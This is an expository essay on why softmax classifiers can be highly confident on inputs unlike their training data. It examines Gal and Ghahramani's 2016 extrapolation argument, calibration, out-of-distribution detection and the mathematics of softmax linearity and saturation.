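# Why softmax classifiers are confident far from their training data, and the extrapolation argument of Gal and Ghahramani (2016)

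## Softmax, logits and confidence

A softmax classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes and gives each class a probability. Classification networks have commonly had this form since the late 1980s, and people tend to read the largest probability as the network's confidence in its answer. A post office could let a machine sort the letters whose zip codes it reads with high confidence and pass the rest to a clerk, and a hospital could do the same with diagnoses. These arrangements depend on confidence falling when an input is unlike anything in the training data, but a softmax classifier can still give one class a probability near 1 for such an input. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) drew attention to this in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2016, and called the high confidence unjustified.

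### From an image to a probability

A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, enters the network as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in a 28 by 28 grid. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last hidden layer produces the final-layer features, a vector *h*. In a small network that Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu trained for illustration in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021), *h* had 64 entries, and images of the same class gave similar patterns across them.

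One linear layer then computes a raw score for each class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant: $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three classes, the digits 7, 1 and 4, and the image produces the logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.107, gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The largest of them, 0.665, is the softmax confidence.

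Adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, and the ratio between two classes' probabilities grows exponentially with the gap. A gap of 1 makes one class 2.7 times as probable as another, and a gap of 14.4 makes it about 1.8 million times as probable. Gaps of that size are ordinary. In *ADS-C*, a paper on protecting classifiers from being copied, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured a median gap of 14.4 between the two highest logits of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The median softmax confidence was above 0.99999. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the median gap was 5.5 and the median confidence was 0.994.

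The probabilities also add up to 1 for every input, and the network has no output for "none of these". The lowest possible confidence for a ten-class network is 0.1, which occurs when all ten logits are equal. A digit classifier can therefore indicate uncertainty about a photograph of a shirt only by spreading its probability evenly over the ten digits.

### What cross-entropy training does to the logits

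The weights come from training on labelled examples, nearly always with the cross-entropy loss. For one example the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class *y*. If the image above really is a 7, the loss is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. If it is a 4, the loss is 2.41. Written in terms of gaps, the formula is

$$\text{loss} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{-(z_y-z_k)}\Big)$$

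Widening the gap between the correct class's logit and any other logit lowers the loss, and no finite gap brings it to zero. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14, although the predicted class is still 7. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss long after the network classifies every training example correctly, by making the same predictions more confident.

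Several groups have caught this happening. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained small networks on arithmetic puzzles and found that, once training accuracy had reached 100%, the updates lined up strongly with the direction that merely scales the logits up. Without a penalty on large weights this went on until the computer's rounding made the loss on many examples exactly zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the matching theorem for linear classifiers. If some linear rule gets every training example right, the loss has no minimum at any finite weights, and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, though only as the logarithm of the number of steps. They then trained a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, on CIFAR-10 far past the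 normal stopping point:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 400 | 2000 | 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of last-layer weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.92% | 8.9% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.01 | 1.18 |

The bottom two rows show that the network makes fewer mistakes on images held back from training, yet its loss on them more than doubles. This happens because the remaining mistakes get more confident as the weights grow, and cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) makes the same point by separating the logits into their relative pattern, which determines the predictions, and their overall scale, which can widen the difference between training and validation loss without changing any prediction.

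*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that networks trained with cross-entropy had logit vectors of average length 11.5, against 0.78 for the same networks trained with squared error, which has a finite target. This suggests that the loss affects the size of the logits in the direction the formula predicts. The factor of fifteen shouldn't be applied to ordinary classifiers, because these were predictive-coding networks, an alternative to the usual design.

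Cross-entropy training supports reading softmax outputs as probabilities only for inputs from the population that produced the training data. Averaged over that whole population, cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the outputs equal the true class probabilities. But the training loss is a sum over training examples, so an image of a shirt adds no term to the loss of a network trained on digits. Two networks with identical losses on digits could give the shirt confidences of 0.15 and 0.99, and the training objective would not favour either. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, generally holds the logits down, but the penalty doesn't depend on the network's outputs for shirts.

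### Two kinds of uncertainty

A handwritten digit can fall halfway between a 1 and a 7, so that careful readers would disagree about it. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that the classes overlap and collecting more digits of the same kind won't separate them. When a digit classifier is given an image of a shirt, the uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as relevant data are added. *JUCAL* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate the two together, gives a test for telling them apart. Someone who knew the exact class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if those probabilities were 50/50.

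*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual division between these two kinds of uncertainty contains contradictions, and traces its popularity in machine learning largely to work by Gal and co-authors in 2016 and 2017. A rough version of the division is still useful for softmax classifiers, because the two kinds behave so differently in experiments. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes a network trained on MNIST and extra, deliberately ambiguous digits. On the ambiguous digits, the network spread its probability over several classes, as it should. On pictures of clothing, the amount of spread was arbitrary and overlapped with the amounts for digits.

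Cross-entropy explains the asymmetry because it penalizes false certainty only on training examples. These included ambiguous digits, some with one label and some with another, but no clothing.

### Three faults that are easy to confuse

People who call neural networks "overconfident" may mean any of three faults. Each requires a different test, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Poor calibration is a fault in a classifier's confidence on normal test data. A classifier is calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the problem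 widely known. A 110-layer network in the paper had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, almost all of it from overconfidence, while a much older five-layer design had 4.9%. The paper's remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant chosen on held-out data. This reduced the larger network's ECE to 1.3% without changing its predicted classes.

That finding no longer holds for some newer networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, and found them underconfident. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time, more often than its confidence implied, and had an ECE of 9.4%. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 3.8%. When the same group fine-tuned such networks on medical images, the newer designs behaved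 more like earlier generations, with calibration error rising along with classification error. Heavy pretraining on similar pictures probably explains more of the ImageNet result than the architecture does. Whether a modern classifier is overconfident on normal test data therefore depends on both the classifier and the data.

Good calibration on the training distribution does not rule out high confidence on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution. If a digit classifier is shown a shirt, no answer is correct. A network could have an ECE of zero on digits and still call every shirt an 8 with confidence 0.99, because that ECE is averaged only over digits. Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume test data from the same distribution as the training data. When this assumption fails, recalibration can make calibration worse. Hekler and colleagues recalibrated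 a network called EVA on clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on badly corrupted ones, where its ECE was 3.4 percentage points higher than without recalibration. Those photographs still showed one of the thousand ImageNet classes, so they differed less from the training data than a shirt does from digits.

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu (2020), in *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering*, studied attacks that alter a single, carefully chosen pixel. The altered picture still has a correct answer, which a person usually sees at once. It is also very close to an ordinary picture when measured in pixels, so distance from the training data doesn't easily explain the error.

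### Two meanings of "far", and a way to keep score

An input can be far from the training data in scale or in content. It is far in scale if its values lie well outside the training range, like a digit with every pixel value multiplied by a thousand, or a blood test entered in the wrong unit. It is unfamiliar in content if its values are of normal size but it shows something the training data did not contain. The shirt is unfamiliar only in content, because its pixels run from black to white just as a digit's do.

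Researchers use "far from the training data" both for inputs of extreme scale and for images with unfamiliar content. Pearce and colleagues point out that a 2019 proof by Matthias Hein and co-authors reaches "far" points by magnifying an input, whereas Pearce and colleagues mean unfamiliar images with pixel values in the normal range. A diagram with a single horizontal axis can't show this difference, because the only way to leave the data is to move further along the line. An image with 784 pixels can differ from the data in many other ways. A program can also catch an image that is far in scale by checking that its pixel values are within bounds, but no such simple check exists for unfamiliar content. A result about one kind of distance is therefore weak evidence about the other until someone tests it.

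The usual score for such tests is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a measure of uncertainty ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more uncertain than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three digits (normal) get softmax confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two shirts (OOD) get 0.90 and 0.60. The shirt has the lower confidence in five of the six digit–shirt pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random guessing gives 50%.

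AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every shirt got a confidence of 0.990 and every digit 0.999, the AUROC would be 100%, although anyone taking the shirts' confidence at face value would be badly misled. Pearce and colleagues report AUROCs between 75% and 99% for plain softmax confidence across common image benchmarks. These results are far better than chance, which rules out the strongest version of the complaint, that softmax confidence carries no information about unfamiliar inputs. They do not show that confidence on those inputs is suitably low.

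Hess and colleagues, citing Gal's 2016 thesis, combined several of these ideas into one explanation. They argue that softmax is "practically a linear function" and therefore extrapolates with unjustified confidence to points far from the training data, that this makes it sensitive to noise, and that this sensitivity partly explains why adversarial attacks succeed. Each of these steps needs to be checked.

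## What Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016

Hess and colleagues build on a claim that Gal and Ghahramani made in one paragraph of their introduction. The paragraph motivates the method their paper develops, MC dropout, which runs a network many times with random units switched off and averages the outputs. Gal and Ghahramani write that people often mistake the softmax output for the model's confidence, but a model can be uncertain even when that output is high. They illustrate this with a two-panel drawing.

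### The drawing

The drawing shows an idealised problem with two classes, in which the input *x* is a single number. One curve, *f(x)*, represents the gap between the two logits, and the softmax then simplifies to the logistic function:

$$p(\text{class 1}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f(x)}}$$

This equals 0.5 where *f* is zero. It approaches 1 as *f* grows and 0 as *f* becomes very negative.

The left panel plots *f(x)* and the right panel plots the resulting probability. The training data lie between two dashed grey lines. A solid line shows the point estimate, the one function that training produced, and it keeps rising outside the grey lines. A dashed red line marks *x\**, a point far from the training data. There, *f* is so large that the classifier assigns *x\** to class 1 with a probability that rounds to 1.

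The shaded area around the solid line shows uncertainty about the function itself. Gal and Ghahramani also pass this whole area through the softmax, which gives a range of probabilities at each *x* instead of a single number. They consider this range a better reflection of how uncertain the class is far from the data. So they object to passing only one function through the softmax, and their remedy still uses the softmax.

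### The argument step by step

Gal and Ghahramani compress the argument into a few sentences. Written out, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A standard classifier applies the softmax to a point estimate, as if that one function were certainly right.
2. The training data do not fix the function away from the training data. Many functions fit equally well and disagree at *x\**.
3. The function that training happens to produce is far from zero at *x\**.
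4. The softmax turns a value far from zero into a probability near 0 or 1.
5. Near-certainty is justified only if the functions that fit the data largely agree on it.
6. Therefore the near-certainty at *x\** is unjustified.

The first premise describes ordinary practice, and the fourth is arithmetic. The fifth is a principle about how to use probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani don't state it, but they need it to conclude that "high" confidence is "unjustified". Anyone who accepts their paper's Bayesian approach will accept the principle.

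Whether the data determine the function depends on which functions are allowed. If *f* had to be a straight line, a large training set would fix its slope closely, and every line that fitted well would give near-certainty at *x\**. The complaint would then fail, because the lines would agree. Neural networks can take many more shapes, so it is plausible that the data don't determine their function.

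Gal and Ghahramani assume, rather than show, that the fitted function ends up far from zero, and they drew the function to match that assumption.

### One function worked out

Suppose that training on inputs between −1 and 1 has produced *f(x)* = 3*x*, and that the classifier goes on using this formula everywhere.

| *x* | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f(x)* | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
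| Probability of class 1 | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.9999 | 0.9999997 |

Within the training range, the classifier's confidence never exceeds 95.3%, or odds of about 20 to 1. At *x* = 5, the odds are about 3.3 million to 1. There were no training examples between 1 and 5, so all of the extra confidence comes from the assumption that the line continues.

Other functions match 3*x* exactly between −1 and 1, and therefore have exactly the same training loss, but continue differently to the right:

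| What *f* does beyond *x* = 1 | *f*(5) | Probability of class 1 at *x* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising at the same slope | 15 | 0.9999997 |
| Stays level | 3 | 0.953 |
| Falls to zero by *x* = 2 and stays there | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turns round and falls at slope −3 | −9 | 0.0001 |

The first and last functions are both nearly certain, but they disagree about the class. Gal and Ghahramani have this situation in mind. Someone who has only one of these functions sees a confident answer and no sign that an equally good fit would reverse it. But the other two rows show that a point estimate doesn't have to be overconfident. A function that levels off is no more confident at *x* = 5 than at the edge of the data, and one that returns to zero gives the most uncertain answer possible, without any averaging over functions.

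Whether real classifiers are overconfident far from their data therefore depends on which of these shapes training tends to produce. All four functions fit the data equally well, so the network's architecture and the way training searches for weights must determine the shape. One of the paper's experiments shows that the curve need not keep rising. An ordinary network, trained to extend a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, predicted 0 at the far test point, which as a logit would have meant a probability of 0.5. That network was predicting a quantity, not a class, so it isn't a counterexample, but it is a reason not to assume that a classifier's curve will have the shape of the solid line.

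### When near-certainty would be right

High confidence far from the data is sometimes correct. Suppose two classes are equally common and each produces normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 0.3, centred on 0.135 for class 1 and −0.135 for class 0. About 99.8% of the measurements then fall between −1 and 1, and the correct logit is 3*x* for every *x*. Someone who knew all this, and was told that a measurement of 5 came from one of the two classes, should be 99.99997% sure that it came from class 1.

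But the same person should be very surprised by the measurement, which lies 16 standard deviations from the centre of class 1. A broken instrument or an object of some third kind would be a far better explanation than either class. So the formula 3*x* may be wrong at *x* = 5, and, separately, the input may belong to neither class.

Gal and Ghahramani's argument concerns the formula. Considering many functions would help only indirectly with an input from neither class, and only if the functions happened to disagree about it. In this example, a person who knows both bell curves has only one function to consider, so the answer would still be 0.9999997.

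### The evidence in the paper

The drawing is captioned as a "sketch" of an "idealised" problem, and its left panel is labelled "Arbitrary function". It was not produced by a trained network. The paper also contains no theorem about how softmax classifiers extrapolate. Its mathematics relates dropout to Bayesian inference, and its experiments test dropout's uncertainty estimates, for example on a gradually rotated handwritten 1.

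How much this matters depends on which of the paragraph's two claims one has in mind. Gal and Ghahramani write that a model *can* be uncertain in its predictions even with a high softmax output. One example is enough to establish that, and either the sketch or *f(x)* = 3*x* will do. They also write that passing a point estimate through a softmax "results in" unjustified high confidence far from the training data. This reads as a general claim about classifiers, so it needs evidence that the logits of trained networks do move away from zero there, which the 2016 paper doesn't provide. That gap is forgivable in a paragraph meant to motivate a method, but later writers have cited the paragraph as if it were a finding.

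Pearce and colleagues provide a little of the missing evidence but argue against generalising from it. They trained a small ReLU network to sort points on a plane into three classes, and its confidence rose far from the data, much as in the sketch. They attribute this failure to the simplicity of the problem. With only two input numbers, the final-layer features are trivial transformations of the input, so the network has nothing to filter out. In a deep image classifier, however, the layers have learned to respond to what distinguishes the training classes, and an unfamiliar picture may produce only a weak response.

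Their other reason is that many of the far points on such a plane are training examples multiplied by a number greater than 1. Scaling up an input to a ReLU network roughly scales up its final-layer features, which raises the softmax confidence. This reason does not apply when a digit classifier is given a picture of a shirt, because the picture is not a scaled-up digit.

This is a strong objection to using the sketch as a guide to inputs with unfamiliar content. It doesn't apply to inputs that are far from the training data in scale. For those inputs, Hein and co-authors proved in 2019 the step that Gal and Ghahramani had assumed, though only for ReLU networks.

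### What Gal's thesis adds

Hess and colleagues instead cite section 1.5 of Gal's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016). This section, in the opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*, repeats the paragraph from the paper almost word for word, with the same drawing and caption. Gal then moves on to Gaussian processes and practical ways of getting uncertainty estimates out of existing networks. The section adds no new argument about the softmax and no measurement, and Gal does not include it in the list of the thesis's most notable new parts on the accompanying web page. The paper and the thesis therefore count as one piece of evidence.

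Section 1.5 never calls the softmax linear. Earlier in the chapter, Gal describes building a classifier by adding a separate final step to a linear model, a logistic function that "squashes" the model's output into a vector of probabilities.

The chapter gives a more realistic example than the sketch, in which a website identifies dog breeds from photographs and someone uploads a photograph of a cat. Gal suggests that the website could reasonably name a breed anyway but add that the photograph lies outside the model's training data. Gal raises the same concern about medical scans that show structures that were not in a diagnostic system's training data.

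The cat is unfamiliar in content, whereas *x\** in the drawing is far from the training data in scale, and the chapter gives no argument connecting the two. To apply the drawing to the cat, the horizontal axis would have to represent something other than the size of the pixel values, such as the strength of a final-layer feature. It would then take an experiment to find out where cats fall on that axis. They might fall far to the right, where the classifier is certain, or close to zero, where it isn't.

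### How the claim grew stronger

Later writers often dropped the "can". Pearce and colleagues collected twelve criticisms of softmax confidence, ten from written work and two from talks. In one, Boult and co-authors (2019) state that misclassification "will occur with high confidence" if an unknown input is far from any known data. In another, Mukhoti, Gal and others (2021) call softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, "inherently inappropriate" for capturing epistemic uncertainty. Elise Jennings went further in a 2019 talk and said that the softmax gives no information about model uncertainty, a claim that the AUROC results rule out.

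The twelve statements are not all independent findings, because Gal is an author of four of the ten written sources and another is Pearce's own thesis. Pearce and colleagues remark that most work in the field criticises softmax uncertainty only informally. The paper by Hein and co-authors is an exception because it contains a proof.

Pearce and colleagues compiled the list to document a belief they thought was exaggerated. Five years later, *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2026) reprinted all twelve statements, added five more and presented them as established criticisms that motivate a new method. One of the additions, from a 2021 paper by Mobiny and co-authors, repeats two of Gal and Ghahramani's sentences almost word for word.

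Akhavan Attar and colleagues study conformal prediction, a technique that returns a set of classes guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the body of their paper, they are more careful than many of the people they quote. They write that unfamiliar inputs "may still" land where the softmax gives confident outputs, which is close to Gal and Ghahramani's modest claim in 2016.

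They compare two CIFAR-100 photographs to show why softmax values are a poor basis for such sets. A trained network classified the first correctly with a confidence of 1.0. It misclassified the second with a confidence of 0.998, and ranked the correct class 27th. A score computed directly from the logits separated the two clearly, with 32.5 for the first and 14.1 for the second. Both photographs come from the same collection as the training data, so the example shows a fault on normal inputs and isn't evidence about extrapolation.

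### Where the word "linear" came in

None of the seventeen statements calls the softmax linear, but Hess and colleagues do in their paper's review of related work. In the same sentence, they write that Gal "shows in a different context" the softmax's unjustified confidence far from the training data.

Hess and colleagues write that Gal "shows" what the 2016 paper illustrated with a sketch of an arbitrary function. Their sentence omits the point estimate, which was Gal and Ghahramani's target, and attributes the extrapolation to the softmax itself. It also gives linearity as the cause, which the section it cites does not. It is unclear whether Hess and colleagues meant to attribute this explanation to Gal or to offer it themselves. They then extend the claim to noise and adversarial attacks, which section 1.5 doesn't support either. Their own theorems don't rely on any of these claims.

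The idea may have come from research on adversarial examples. A few paragraphs later, Hess and colleagues mention a 2015 paper in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed such examples to linearity, and they note that others have questioned this explanation. But Goodfellow and co-authors were writing about the linearity that designers build into deep networks to make them easier to train, not about the softmax.

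*Know Your Limits* (2020) gives the network and the softmax different roles than Hess and colleagues do. It offers a proof that common uncertainty measures for ReLU classifiers can't reliably identify OOD inputs, and attributes this to the combination of a piecewise affine network and a saturating softmax. The network is linear plus a constant within each region of the input space, and the softmax flattens out as it nears 0 or 1. This fits the 2016 drawing much better than a linear softmax does. In the left panel *f* keeps rising, and in the right panel the probability levels off at 1, whereas a linear function of *f* would rise past 1.

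## In what sense a softmax classifier is linear

Taken literally, "practically a linear function" is wrong about the softmax, because its outputs level off near 0 and 1. But its input logits are a linear function of the final-layer features, and the output keeps part of that linearity. An older edition of *Softmax Regression*, a chapter in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, states that the softmax is nonlinear but a softmax classifier without hidden layers is still a linear model. Hess and colleagues may have meant something like this.

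### Where the softmax is nearly straight

The softmax is nearly linear when the logits are close together. With *K* classes and an average logit of $\bar z$, the probability of class *i* is then roughly $1/K + (z_i-\bar z)/K$, which follows from a formula in the current edition of Dive into Deep Learning. The table shows this approximation for the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example and for multiples of them.

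| Logits | Softmax confidence | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506 | 0.500 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.667 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | 2.000 |

The close match in the second row is partly coincidence, since the same linear formula gives the third class a probability of 0 instead of 0.090. In the last row, the formula gives a "probability" of 2. The softmax is therefore close to linear only while the classifier is undecided, but the extrapolation argument concerns classifiers that are nearly certain.

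### The log-odds are linear

Dividing one class's probability by another's cancels the sum in the denominator:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_j}} = e^{z_i-z_j}$$

Taking the logarithm and writing each logit as $z_k = w_k\cdot h + b_k$ gives

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = (w_i-w_j)\cdot h + (b_i-b_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds of class *i* against class *j*. The right side is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so adding 1 to a feature changes the log-odds by the same amount however large the feature already is. This holds exactly for every pair of classes.

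Two classes are equally probable where their log-odds are zero. This condition is a single linear equation in *h*, so the boundary between them is a line if there are two features, a plane if there are three, and a flat 63-dimensional surface if there are 64. Any other fixed value of the log-odds gives a surface parallel to the boundary. The boundary can bend in pixel space because the hidden layers compute *h* nonlinearly from the image. The course notes *From Linear Models to Neural Networks* describe a neural classifier as a linear classifier trained together with the features it uses.

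The logarithm of a single probability is not linear:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the log-odds, but it is a nonlinear function of the logits. *Sigsoftmax* (2018) correctly describes the logarithm of the softmax as a linear combination of the logits and a vector of ones, but the coefficient on the ones is this nonlinear term. Hess and colleagues cite *Sigsoftmax* shortly after their sentence about Gal, so it is another possible source of the word "linear".

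### Length and angle

The product $w_k\cdot h$ equals the length of $w_k$ times the length of *h* times the cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between them. Pearce and colleagues use this to rewrite the softmax, leaving out the constants $b_k$, which they found to be small in trained networks:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k)}{\sum_j \exp(\lVert w_j\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_j)}$$

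If *h* keeps its direction, its angles to the weight vectors stay fixed, and doubling its length doubles every logit. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.665. Doubling the length of *h* raises the confidence to 0.867, and multiplying the length by five raises it to 0.993. Pearce and colleagues prove that the largest probability rises with the length of *h* for any arrangement of the weight vectors, unless classes tie exactly for the largest logit. If just two classes tie, for example, the confidence can stay at 0.5.

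Guo and colleagues' temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant *T*, the temperature, so halving *T* is equivalent to doubling the length of the features. A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the classes, and a low one concentrates it on the leading class. Temperature scaling uses the same *T* for all inputs, so it can lower confidence overall. But if two inputs have features in the same direction, the classifier remains more confident about the one with longer features.

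The scale of the logits also depends on choices that people don't usually think of as setting a temperature. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) lists the initial weights, layer width and normalization layers. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) separates the size of the weights from the scale of the logits in an experiment on grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after memorizing its training data. Raising the norm setting from 1.0 to 1.15 made the delay 3.4 times as long. But across a grid of norms and temperatures, the delay followed the effective scale of the logits, which suggests that weight size mattered mainly through that scale.

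Leaving out the constants $b_k$ is harmless for very long features but can be misleading at moderate lengths. *From Linear Models to Neural Networks* fits a classifier without hidden layers to three clusters of points on a plane, all centred within three units of the origin. At the point (0, 2) the logits are 4.3 for the orange class, 0.4 for yellow and −4.7 for purple, and the classifier chooses orange with a confidence of 0.98. As the point moves straight up, the confidence falls at first, because yellow's logit grows slightly faster than orange's. The two classes tie at (0, 41), and at (0, 200) the classifier chooses yellow with a confidence of 0.9999999. A linear classifier's confidence can therefore fall as the input moves away from the data, before rising close to 1 for a different class.

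### Confidence is not closeness

The length-and-angle formula has no term for where the training examples lie. Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no constants. The log-odds are then twice the first feature. Suppose the training examples of class 1 cluster around (2, 0).

| Features | Distance from the cluster's centre | Log-odds | Confidence in class 1 |
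|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0.982 |
| (0.5, 0) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.731 |
| (10, 0) | 8 | 20 | 0.999999998 |
| (2, 50) | 50 | 4 | 0.982 |

The point nearest to the centre gets the lowest confidence because it lies towards the boundary. The point at (10, 0) gets higher confidence than any typical training example. The feature vector at (2, 50) is 25 times as long as the one at the centre but almost at right angles to the weight vector. These two effects cancel exactly, so the confidence is the same as at the centre.

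Hess and colleagues prove that the predicted class is always the one whose centroid is nearest to *h*, for a suitable set of centroids at equal distances from the origin. This is consistent with the previous point, because they construct the centroids from the weights of the last layer, not by averaging training examples, and the theorem concerns only which centroid is nearest, not how near it is. Like Pearce and colleagues, they conclude that confidence is high when the features are long and point towards a centroid.

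An unfamiliar input can still get a low confidence if its feature vector is short or falls between the classes. According to Pearce and colleagues, to look more uncertain than 95% of the training data, an input must, roughly speaking, land closer to a decision boundary than those training points do, and being far from all the training data is not enough.

### Saturation, and why the softmax doesn't amplify noise

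Hess and colleagues' sentence goes on to say that extrapolation makes the softmax "very sensitive to noise". The derivative of the softmax points the other way. If each logit changes by a small amount $\Delta z_i$, the probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta p_i \approx p_i\,(\Delta z_i-\mu), \qquad \mu=\sum_j p_j\,\Delta z_j$$

a formula that *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) uses to study what happens when engineers remove parts of a network. Here *μ* is the average change, weighted by the probabilities. When one class has nearly all the probability, *μ* is almost equal to that class's own change, so the bracket is close to zero for the leading class. For every other class, $p_i$ is close to zero. Either way the product is tiny, and this flattening is called saturation.

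The same change in the logits moves the confidence less when the top logit is further ahead. If the logits are 2, 1 and 0, lowering the top one by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reduces the confidence from 0.665 to 0.625. If they are 10, 5 and 0, the same change reduces it only from 0.9933 to 0.9918. Ullah and Khojasteh measured a median gap of 14.4 between the top two logits on CIFAR-10. At that gap, counting only the top two classes, changing the gap by 0.01 moves the confidence by about six billionths.

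A Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs, turns this into a guarantee for all logits. Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*, proved that the softmax's constant is at most 1, and many later papers used that figure. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that it is exactly 1/2 for all the usual measures of distance.

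*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that the softmax stretches Euclidean distances by a factor of at most 1/2. If *v* is a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1, we can draw one entry at random, choosing the *i*-th with probability $p_i$. The greatest stretch at a given point equals the largest variance of this draw over all such lists. Numbers between *a* and *b* have a variance of at most $(b-a)^2/4$, and two entries of *v* differ by at most √2, so the variance is at most 1/2. The softmax approaches this limit when two classes each have a probability of about one half. When one class has a probability near 1, the draw almost always returns the same entry, so the variance and the stretch are close to zero.

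Nair also added small random changes to the logits of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, for 25,000 images from CIFAR-100 and from ImageNet. The resulting change in the softmax probabilities stayed well below half the size of the change in the logits.

The softmax therefore shrinks differences between logits, and any amplification of noise must happen before it. Hess and colleagues themselves note, a page after their remark about noise, that the Lipschitz constant of the softmax is below 1, so the softmax adds no factor to their bound on the sensitivity of the whole network, $L_p\lVert W\rVert$. Here $L_p$ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers that compute the features, and $\lVert W\rVert$ is the size of the last layer's weights.

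Whether we attribute large logits to the softmax or to the layers before it is partly a matter of convention. If the softmax first multiplies its inputs by λ, Nair's constant becomes λ/2, so a softmax with a temperature of 0.1 (λ = 10) can stretch differences fivefold near a tie. In a standard classifier, the temperature is 1 and the scale comes from the weights and features, before the softmax is applied.

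The softmax doesn't affect which class a trained network predicts. It keeps the logits in the same order, so the class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability. If noise changes the predicted class, it has already changed which logit is largest, and replacing the softmax with any other order-preserving function would leave the error in place. The softmax can still contribute to such errors indirectly during training, because ever larger gaps between logits can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss, and the earlier layers may become more sensitive in producing those gaps.

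### What a saturated softmax hides

Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a confidence very close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. In the common 32-bit format, this happens once the top two logits differ by about 17. The gap can then keep growing without changing the reported confidence.

Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox in three ways so that ResNet-50 classified it as a radio with a confidence of 1 each time. The largest logits for the three versions were about 100, 500 and 4,000. No image in the ImageNet validation set produced a logit above about 52, and the highest for the radio class was about 23. Anyone looking at the logits would have seen that something was wrong, but the softmax output didn't distinguish the three images.

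Logits can also be very large while the confidence is modest. Ozbulak and colleagues raised the logits of two classes together, which kept the confidence near 0.6 while the altered images became better at fooling a second network. The gap between the two largest logits stayed small, which explains the modest confidence without any appeal to rounding.

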